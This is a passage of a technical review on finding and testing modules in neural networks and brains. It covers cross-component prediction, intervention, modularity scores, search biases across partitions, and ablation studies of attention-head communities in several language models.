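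They then fitted MR-LFADS to recordings from five regions in mice that were deciding whether to lick left or right. On some trials, the experimenters had silenced one region, the anterior lateral motor cortex, with light. Liu and colleagues left those trials out of the fitting and imitated the silencing by setting that region's outgoing messages to zero in the model. The model correctly predicted that the parts of the thalamus with strong connections to the silenced region would change most, the midbrain reticular nucleus least, and the other two regions by amounts in between.

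This is stronger evidence than a good score on ordinary trials, because a model that had learned only common causes would be unlikely to get it right. The test is still modest, since there are only 12 ways to choose the most and least affected of four regions, and anatomy alone would have suggested the thalamus as the most affected.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reconstructing activity accurately doesn't guarantee that a model has identified the communication correctly. If an unrecorded region drives several recorded ones, passive recordings can't show whether the recorded regions send each other information or only share an input. Liu and colleagues think their model may be most useful for suggesting which perturbations to try. An artificial network has no unrecorded regions unless the researcher leaves some out.

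### How prediction and intervention divide the work

Perturbing a brain region is difficult and usually possible at only a few sites, so Venkatesh and colleagues propose using observed flows to choose the sites. This argument is weaker for artificial networks. Replacing the output of one attention head and recording every later head takes one extra pass over the inputs, so testing all 1,200 heads of GPT2-XL takes 1,200 passes. This is feasible, so a researcher who only wants to know whether single heads affect one another does not need prediction.

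However, intervening on single heads can miss redundant signals. If two heads send the same information to a third, replacing either one may change little, because the other still supplies it. The researcher has to replace both at once, and GPT2-XL has 719,400 pairs of heads to search, or about 287 million triples if three heads send the same information. Prediction can narrow the search, since heads that carry the same information predict each other well.

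Prediction can also show which directions of the source to change. The researcher can swap the source's activations along only the directions that reduced-rank regression finds. If the target doesn't respond, those directions were probably predictive because of a common cause. If it does respond, the researcher learns that the source sends a signal and something about what the signal contains. A component that never predicts the target may still control what reaches it, as the gate described above does, so some interventions should also cover components with low prediction scores.

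Finally, a researcher can hold out interventions as well as inputs, as Liu and colleagues did. The researcher fits the predictor on ordinary runs and scores it on runs with swapped source activations. In the duck and shadow example, the R² on ordinary photographs is 0.5. If the researcher swaps in the duck track's output from another photograph, the predictions change with the new duck count while the shadow count stays the same, and the R² falls to −0.5. If the shadow track instead took the duck count and added the other shadows to it, the R² would stay at 0.5.

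## Finding and testing modules when the boundaries are unknown

A neuroscientist who wants to predict one brain region from another can start from an anatomical map. Nearby cells in the cortex tend to do similar work, and some areas, such as V1, look different from their neighbours under a microscope. The map may be wrong in places, but it gives a first guess. Artificial networks have no such map. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so a neuron's position doesn't indicate which others it belongs with. The architecture defines layers, attention heads and neurons, but a module could be part of one of these or a group spread over many layers. The number and sizes of the modules are also unknown in advance, as *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) points out.

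### Where proposals come from

Many researchers start from the weights. Each neuron becomes a node in a graph, and each weight becomes an edge whose strength is the size of the weight. Most people ignore the direction of the edges, for simplicity. They then look for groups with strong edges inside and weak edges between, often by maximising a score called Q:

Q = Σ_c (e_c − a_c²)

Here e_c is the share of the graph's total edge strength that lies inside group c, and a_c is the share of all edge ends, weighted by strength, that belong to the group's units. Joining the edge ends at random would put about a_c² of the strength inside the group, so Q measures the excess of within-group strength over chance. Putting every unit in one group gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. With two groups, Q can't exceed ½.

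The normalised cut, a score closely related to Q, divides the strength of the edges leaving each group by the total strength attached to that group's units and sums the results over the groups. Lower values are better. When two groups have equal total strength, Q is ½ minus half the normalised cut, so the two scores rank such splits identically.

Daniel Filan and colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) grouped neurons by their weights in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. CHAI (2021) reports that many trained networks were significantly more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights. These included networks trained with pruning (deleting weak weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training).

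However, a weight graph gives little information about activity. It usually leaves out each unit's bias, a constant that can decide whether the unit ever becomes active.

Lange and colleagues replaced the weights with a similarity score for each pair of units in a layer, then maximised Q. They tried eight scores. Upstream scores compare how two units respond to inputs, for example by the size of the covariance between their activations. Downstream scores compare how changes in the two units affect the network's output or loss. They trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits, discarded 21 that did badly, and searched each hidden layer of 64 units for groups.

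Different upstream scores mostly grouped units similarly, and so did different downstream scores, but upstream and downstream scores produced very different groups in the same layer. This difference was already present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. Held-out prediction between components is an upstream measure because it uses activations alone, so the modules it finds may not match the groups of units that work together on the output.

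Dropout raised Q more than any other training choice, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower Q. It did so by making the units within each group near-copies of one another, so that the next layer still got the information when one of them was off. They admit that this redundancy has little to do with the usual idea of a module. Near-copies also predict one another almost perfectly, so a method based on prediction would find the same groups and wrongly count them as modules.

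Finding the best grouping exactly is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for large graphs. Lange and colleagues approximated it by starting from a quick division and then moving random units between groups.

Proposing modules from co-activation takes the least compute. A researcher records which heads or neurons are active on which inputs and groups those that tend to be active together. This needs no gradients and works at the scale of language models, but it is also the method most likely to group components only because they share a common cause. For example, two heads that respond to the start of a sentence will be active together even if they are otherwise unrelated.

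### Separate wiring, mixed functions

A clean division of the weights does not guarantee a clean division of work. Béna and Goodman (2021) tested the link between the two in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, using a network built in two halves. Each half had 100 densely connected neurons and received its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether both had the same parity. Each half therefore needed to send the other only one bit, whether its digit was odd.

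They varied the number of connections between the halves from 1 to 10,000 in each direction, and measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained the readout of each half, through a bottleneck of five neurons, to identify either digit. For each digit, they looked for the small set of weights that could identify it, and counted how many of those weights lay in each half. They also measured how much each half's activity changed when only the other half's digit changed.

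If a fraction p of the possible connections between the halves exists, Q = ½(1 − p)/(1 + p). On the first and third measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, where fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction remain. On the second it rose gradually, with no substantial increase until Q was about 0.4. At Q = 0.35, a value most people would call modular, the halves could have little or no specialisation. About 18% of the possible connections remain at that value, enough to send far more than one bit, and nothing in the training discouraged the halves from sending the extra information.

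This was one small architecture and one task, so the threshold of 0.49 probably won't carry over to other networks. The general warning still seems sound, and *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) suggests a reason. Signals can travel in several steps, so structural modules become functional ones only if these longer paths also stay within the module boundaries. The paper proposes measuring this in networks of varying modularity but doesn't report it as a result.

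### The split with the least exchange

If wiring is an unreliable guide to module boundaries, one could choose the partition whose parts exchange the least information, as researchers seeking a better definition of modularity have proposed. In principle, one would try every way of cutting the network in two, measure how much information passes between the parts by setting values in one and observing the other, and take the cut with the least exchange as the boundary. The average exchange over all cuts, divided by the minimum, would measure how modular the network is. The same procedure could split each part again.

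They acknowledged that this takes far too much computation for a real network. They suggested sampling cuts to estimate the average, searching with a genetic algorithm, and using a faster substitute for most of the search, with occasional checks against the full measure. Held-out prediction is an obvious candidate for the substitute.

For example, eight units might form two blocks of four. Every unit has a variance of 1, and the correlation between two units is 0.6 within a block and 0.1 across blocks. A researcher who doesn't know the blocks could try all 35 ways of dividing the units into two groups of four, predicting each group from the other with a linear predictor and unlimited data.

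In the true split, each target unit has a correlation of 0.1 with each of the four source units. The best predictor uses the sum of the source units, which has a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.6 = 11.2 and a covariance of 0.4 with the target, so R² = 0.4²/11.2 = 0.014. If each group instead contains two units from each block, two of the source units come from the target unit's own block. Their sum has a variance of 3.2 and a covariance of 1.2 with the target, so R² = 1.2²/3.2 = 0.45, and the other two source units add almost nothing.

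| How the two groups divide the blocks | Number of such splits | Cross-prediction R² | Q, using correlations as edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 0 and 0 + 4 (true split) | 1 | 0.014 | 0.32 |
| 3 + 1 and 1 + 3 | 16 | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| 2 + 2 and 2 + 2 | 18 | 0.45 | −0.14 |

The average over all 35 splits is 0.41, about 29 times the minimum. If every pair of the eight units had a correlation of 0.3, every equal split would score 0.19, so the ratio would be 1.

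The second network also shows a problem with looking for the partition that exchanges the least information. This network has no modules, and when it is split into two groups of four units, the groups share 0.37 bits if the activations are normal. A single unit shares only 0.18 bits with the other seven, because one unit has less information to share. A search for the smallest amount would therefore keep splitting off single units. The proposers saw that small parts exchange little and wanted a weighting to correct for this, but hadn't settled on one. Comparing only partitions of the same sizes avoids the problem, but requires fixing the sizes beforehand.

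Using prediction instead of intervention introduces errors, because prediction measures shared information. In the earlier example of a network that counts ducks and shadows on two separate tracks, the tracks predict each other with an R² of 0.5, so a search might well put them in one module. Conversely, a gate that rarely changes its value could control a group of heads and still be put in a different module. Prediction is therefore better for shortlisting candidate modules than for choosing among them.

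### Searching through partitions overfits

Twelve attention heads can be split into two groups in 2,047 ways (2¹¹ − 1), 462 of which put six heads in each group. With any number of groups, there are more than 4 million partitions. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 10⁴³ two-way splits, too many to search exhaustively.

Suppose the twelve heads have no modules, and every six-and-six split has a true R² of 0.30. Because the test set is limited, each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of, say, 0.02. If the errors were independent, the lowest of the 462 scores would be about 0.24 on average, and a researcher who reported it would seem to have found a boundary. Splits that share most of their heads have similar errors, which reduces this downward bias but doesn't eliminate it.

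A second bias comes from overfitting, which lowers held-out R², so a search for low scores favours splits where the predictor overfits most. Suppose each head outputs 64 numbers, the researcher has 2,000 independent inputs, and the source could truly explain half of the target's variance whichever way the heads are split. The expected least-squares score is about 0.38 when six heads predict the other six, but about 0.23 when eleven heads predict the twelfth. The search would then identify a single head as a module only because its predictor had too many weights for the data. With 100,000 inputs the difference nearly disappears.

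The protection against both biases is to split the documents into three sets:

1. On the first set, fit the predictors for every candidate partition, in both directions. Any ridge penalty comes from an inner split of this set.
2. On the second set, score the candidates and pick the one with the lowest cross-prediction.
3. On the third set, score the chosen partition once, together with random partitions that have the same group sizes.

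In the example without modules, the chosen split would score about 0.24 on the second set and 0.30 on the third, the same as random splits. If the chosen split still scored 0.10 on the third set while random splits averaged 0.30, the boundary would be real on texts of that kind.

Heads in neighbouring layers read nearly the same residual stream, so a split into early and late layers can score better than a random partition that mixes layers, even without any interesting organisation behind it. Random partitions remove this advantage if each module has as many heads from each layer as the corresponding module in the partition being tested.

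Beating random partitions is also a fairly weak test. Some pairs of heads always correlate more than others, so in almost any network the best split will truly be better than the average one. A stricter control repeats the whole search on an untrained copy of the network or on randomly rotated activations. The rotation keeps the total pattern of variance but destroys any special role of individual heads or units. If the best split of the rotated activations scores as low as the best split of the real ones, the boundaries found in the real activations don't mean much.

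### Any activity splits cleanly in the right basis

So far the search has divided up units or heads. It could instead treat modules as sets of directions and look for the directions that separate best.

This search always succeeds because the principal components of any set of activations are uncorrelated with one another, so a linear predictor fitted on some of them can't do better than predicting the mean of each of the others. In the eight-unit example, the first principal component is the sum of all eight units, the second is the difference between the blocks, and the other six are differences within a block. If one group contains the first component and three of the last six, and the other group contains the rest, the cross-prediction R² is exactly zero. This is lower than the 0.014 of the true split, even though the first component mixes the two blocks equally.

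All 127 two-way splits of the eight components score zero, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. The network in which every pair has a correlation of 0.3 gets the same perfect score. Separate test data doesn't help, because principal components computed from a large sample are also nearly uncorrelated on new inputs. Low prediction between subspaces is therefore no evidence of modules if a researcher was free to choose the subspaces. A nonlinear predictor may still find relations between principal components, but the search could then find directions where that predictor also fails.

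This objection doesn't apply to heads, because the architecture fixes their boundaries. Rotating one head's output leaves a linear prediction score unchanged, and no step of the search mixes two heads. There is also some reason to treat individual neurons as special, since the network applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. There is much less reason to treat the residual stream's coordinates as special. Layers read the stream through weight matrices, so rotating it and changing those matrices to match would leave the network's output essentially the same.

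In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) show how much the basis matters. They borrowed a standard from neuropsychology called double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second part does the reverse. They trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and compared two tasks that have little in common, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They then searched for two sets of directions, one sufficient for each task, zeroed each set in turn, and measured accuracy on held-out data.

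The dissociation index rises with selective damage and falls with collateral damage. In networks whose units use a smooth version of "turn negatives into zero", assigning whole units to the tasks gave 0.59, and allowing a rotation gave 0.73. In networks whose units squash their input into the range from −1 to 1, assigning units gave 0.00, and a more thorough search over unit assignments gave 0.08. A rotation gave 0.37, and a more general linear map gave 0.47. A researcher who looked only at individual units would have concluded that the second kind of network has no modules for these tasks.

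This result avoids the problem with principal components because the test measures damage to a task, not low prediction. Removing an arbitrary half of the principal components would usually damage both tasks. But Saha and colleagues told the method which two tasks to separate, so they tested boundaries between known functions and did not discover unknown ones. Their evidence for larger models is weaker. In image and language models, they scored the directions by whether similar items ended up close together. For one image model, a ratio measuring how selectively the "style" directions grouped pictures of the same style rose from 1.1 with whole units to 16.1 with a general linear map. This shows that the information is separable, but they left the matching ablation for future work.

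### Head communities under ablation

Ablation means disabling a component to see what the network loses. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, used it to check communities of heads proposed by co-activation. For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded how sharply each head concentrated its attention, and marked the head as on if this value was above the head's median. A logistic regression then predicted each head's state from the states of all the others, and its coefficients became the edges of a graph. This is close to held-out prediction between components, but Xu did not use held-out data. Xu clustered the graph, chose a promising community, set its outputs to zero, and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same number of heads.

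In two ordinary language models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, all four tests passed. The clearest result came from ten heads in the first two layers of OLMo, tested on natural text. Removing them cut next-token accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, while removing random sets of heads slightly lowered the loss. Removing nine early heads from Pythia cut accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% but raised the loss by only 0.05, so a researcher who looked only at the loss might have dismissed them.

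Some of these passes are weaker evidence than they appear. Two used artificial sequences that the models could hardly predict even before ablation, when OLMo's accuracy was 1%. With only five random sets for comparison, a community that is no different from them would still do the most damage one time in six. On natural text, Xu describes the random sets as matched in size but not in layer, and early heads may matter more than late ones wherever the boundaries lie. Xu also used a known classification of heads to choose the number of clusters and the candidate community, and ran the ablation on the same inputs as the clustering. Reusing the inputs is a smaller worry, because the ablation measures something that wasn't used in the clustering.

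The failed case was OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of the 64 specialised blocks in a layer. On natural text, clustering its heads did not recover the known head types, with agreement of 0.006 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Xu first grouped the inputs by the experts they used, agreement in one group rose to 0.191. Ten random groupings averaged 0.085 and none reached 0.191, which was 3.05 standard deviations above their mean. But when Xu removed the resulting 22-head community by zeroing its heads, the model's loss fell by 0.65 on inputs in that group and by 1.25 on the rest. So although the pattern was statistically real, the heads were not doing anything useful together. Zeroing a head is a crude intervention, though, and a gentler one might have given a different result.

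*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) proposed communities of heads from the weights alone, using the composition score, which Merullo and colleagues had found mostly noisy for whole heads. Wang improved on this by comparing each pair of heads with other pairs of the same type and the same distance between layers, and keeping only those that stood out. In GPT-2 small, this left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. A standard algorithm for maximising Q then sorted the heads into five communities, which were stable over ten runs. Each community spanned at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so a search that treated layers as modules would have missed all of them.

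One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which copy patterns from earlier in the text. For example, after seeing "A B ... A", they predict "B". Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much lower its loss was on the repeat. Freezing the 30 heads at their average outputs removed 94.7% of this advantage. Freezing five random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the community, removed a median of 1.9%. Similar ablations worked in six models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters.

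The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, and Wang concludes that the other 25 members carry redundant machinery that tests of single heads miss. This is plausible, but a tighter control would freeze the five induction heads together with 25 random ones. If that also removed about 95%, the other 25 members would matter no more than random heads. Wang ablated only this community, because its function was known in advance, so the result is little evidence of whether the other four communities do anything as a group.

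### Modules defined by topic or task

*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds modules by simultaneously sorting neurons and the texts the network processes. Each module pairs a set of neurons with a set of texts on which those neurons are strongly active, and every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one module. The algorithm maximises the average activation inside the modules multiplied by a balance score, the harmonic mean of the module sizes, which is small when any module is tiny. For two modules of sizes 100 and 100 the score is 100, and for sizes 199 and 1 it is about 2. The algorithm moves each neuron to its best module, then does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing changes.

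The algorithm scored higher on this objective than standard clustering methods did on the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. With ten modules in the smallest model, it scored 12.0, against 7.9 for the best alternative. This is expected because the alternatives optimise something else. Yu and colleagues also report that their modules capture more meaningful topics and do better in downstream tasks. But "decoupled" here means only that no neuron belongs to two modules. The objective does not penalise dependence between the modules' activations. An easy test for such dependence would be to predict each module's activations from those of the others on new texts.

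In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared language models with the human brain, where separate networks support language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. They collected 46 tasks from these four domains. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference in answers and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

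Two tasks from the same domain had an average neuron overlap of 12.9%, against 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Han and colleagues then disabled one task's top neurons and measured accuracy on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Language neurons were the most selective, since disabling them lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on language tasks and by less than 0.5 on others. Disabling formal reasoning neurons caused the largest drop within their own domain (32.0 points, against 3.0 in other domains), and disabling social reasoning neurons caused the smallest (7.9 against 2.0). When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by overlap without using the domain labels, the groups largely matched the four domains. In GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, the overlap separated only language tasks from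 the rest, so shared vocabulary within a domain probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

This is the strongest evidence here that language models divide their work in a way that people would recognise, but it is evidence about tasks. An overlap of 12.9% means that even two tasks from the same domain mostly depend on different neurons, so a domain is not a fixed group of neurons with a clear boundary. The study also did not measure whether a domain's neurons interact more with one another than with the rest. Many of them are in the same layers, where they can't send signals to one another.

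A partition may also hold for only some kinds of input. Xu found that, within the same model, communities from artificial sequences hardly matched those from natural text, with scores between 0.00 and 0.15 on the same scale of agreement. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* reports that the influence between attention heads changed when only the instruction changed and the facts in the prompt stayed the same. In one model, a head's influence on a later one more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238.

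The study also switched the model's task by editing its activations, then fitted one linear map from an earlier head to a later one before the edit and another after it. It used the maps to predict the effect of a separate intervention. In Gemma-2-9B, the map fitted to the current condition had 53.6% less error than the average of the two maps, but in Qwen3-14B it had only 5.0% less. A single partition fitted to all texts at once might describe Qwen's heads well enough and Gemma's badly, so researchers should check the boundaries separately on each kind of input.

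### Training a network to have modules

One can also fix the boundaries in advance and train the network to fit them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, first measured how modular ordinary networks are. Their score is the share of a layer's squared weights that connect neurons in the same cluster. For an image classifier split into two clusters, even a good clustering algorithm reached only 0.6, where chance is 0.5. They then added this score to the training objective, so that training favored strong weights within clusters. They assigned neurons to clusters arbitrarily, because choosing the initial clusters carefully made no lasting difference.

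A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face) perfectly with every component fully divided into clusters. In the image classifier, the circuits needed for each label became smaller and so easier to study. But the clusters were no more specialised than those of ordinary networks. One cluster of the modular classifier was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters of the ordinary classifier also specialised in labels. In language models, the clusters didn't specialise in either the modular or the ordinary version, and in a chemistry test on Gemma the ordinary model did better than the modular one. The penalty applies to individual weight matrices, so in a transformer the clusters can still exchange information through the residual stream and the attention heads.

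Two clusters that process the same image will predict each other even if their weights are fully separate, so the prediction score would not fall to zero. Someone could train on that score directly, as a commenter on Christiano's post suggested in 2021. Lange and colleagues expect difficulties with a related plan, maximising Q on the similarity between units during training. It may need large batches of data, and the activity and the grouping would reinforce each other, making accidental groups from the first steps permanent. They suggest letting units belong partly to several groups.

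A network can be trained with a penalty on how well one half's activations can be linearly predicted from the other's. This penalty falls if the halves separate, but it also falls if they keep sharing information in a form that a linear predictor can't use, such as the exclusive-or of two units. To tell which has happened, the researcher has to test the finished network with a larger predictor that wasn't used in training, then swap one half's activations and see whether the other half responds.
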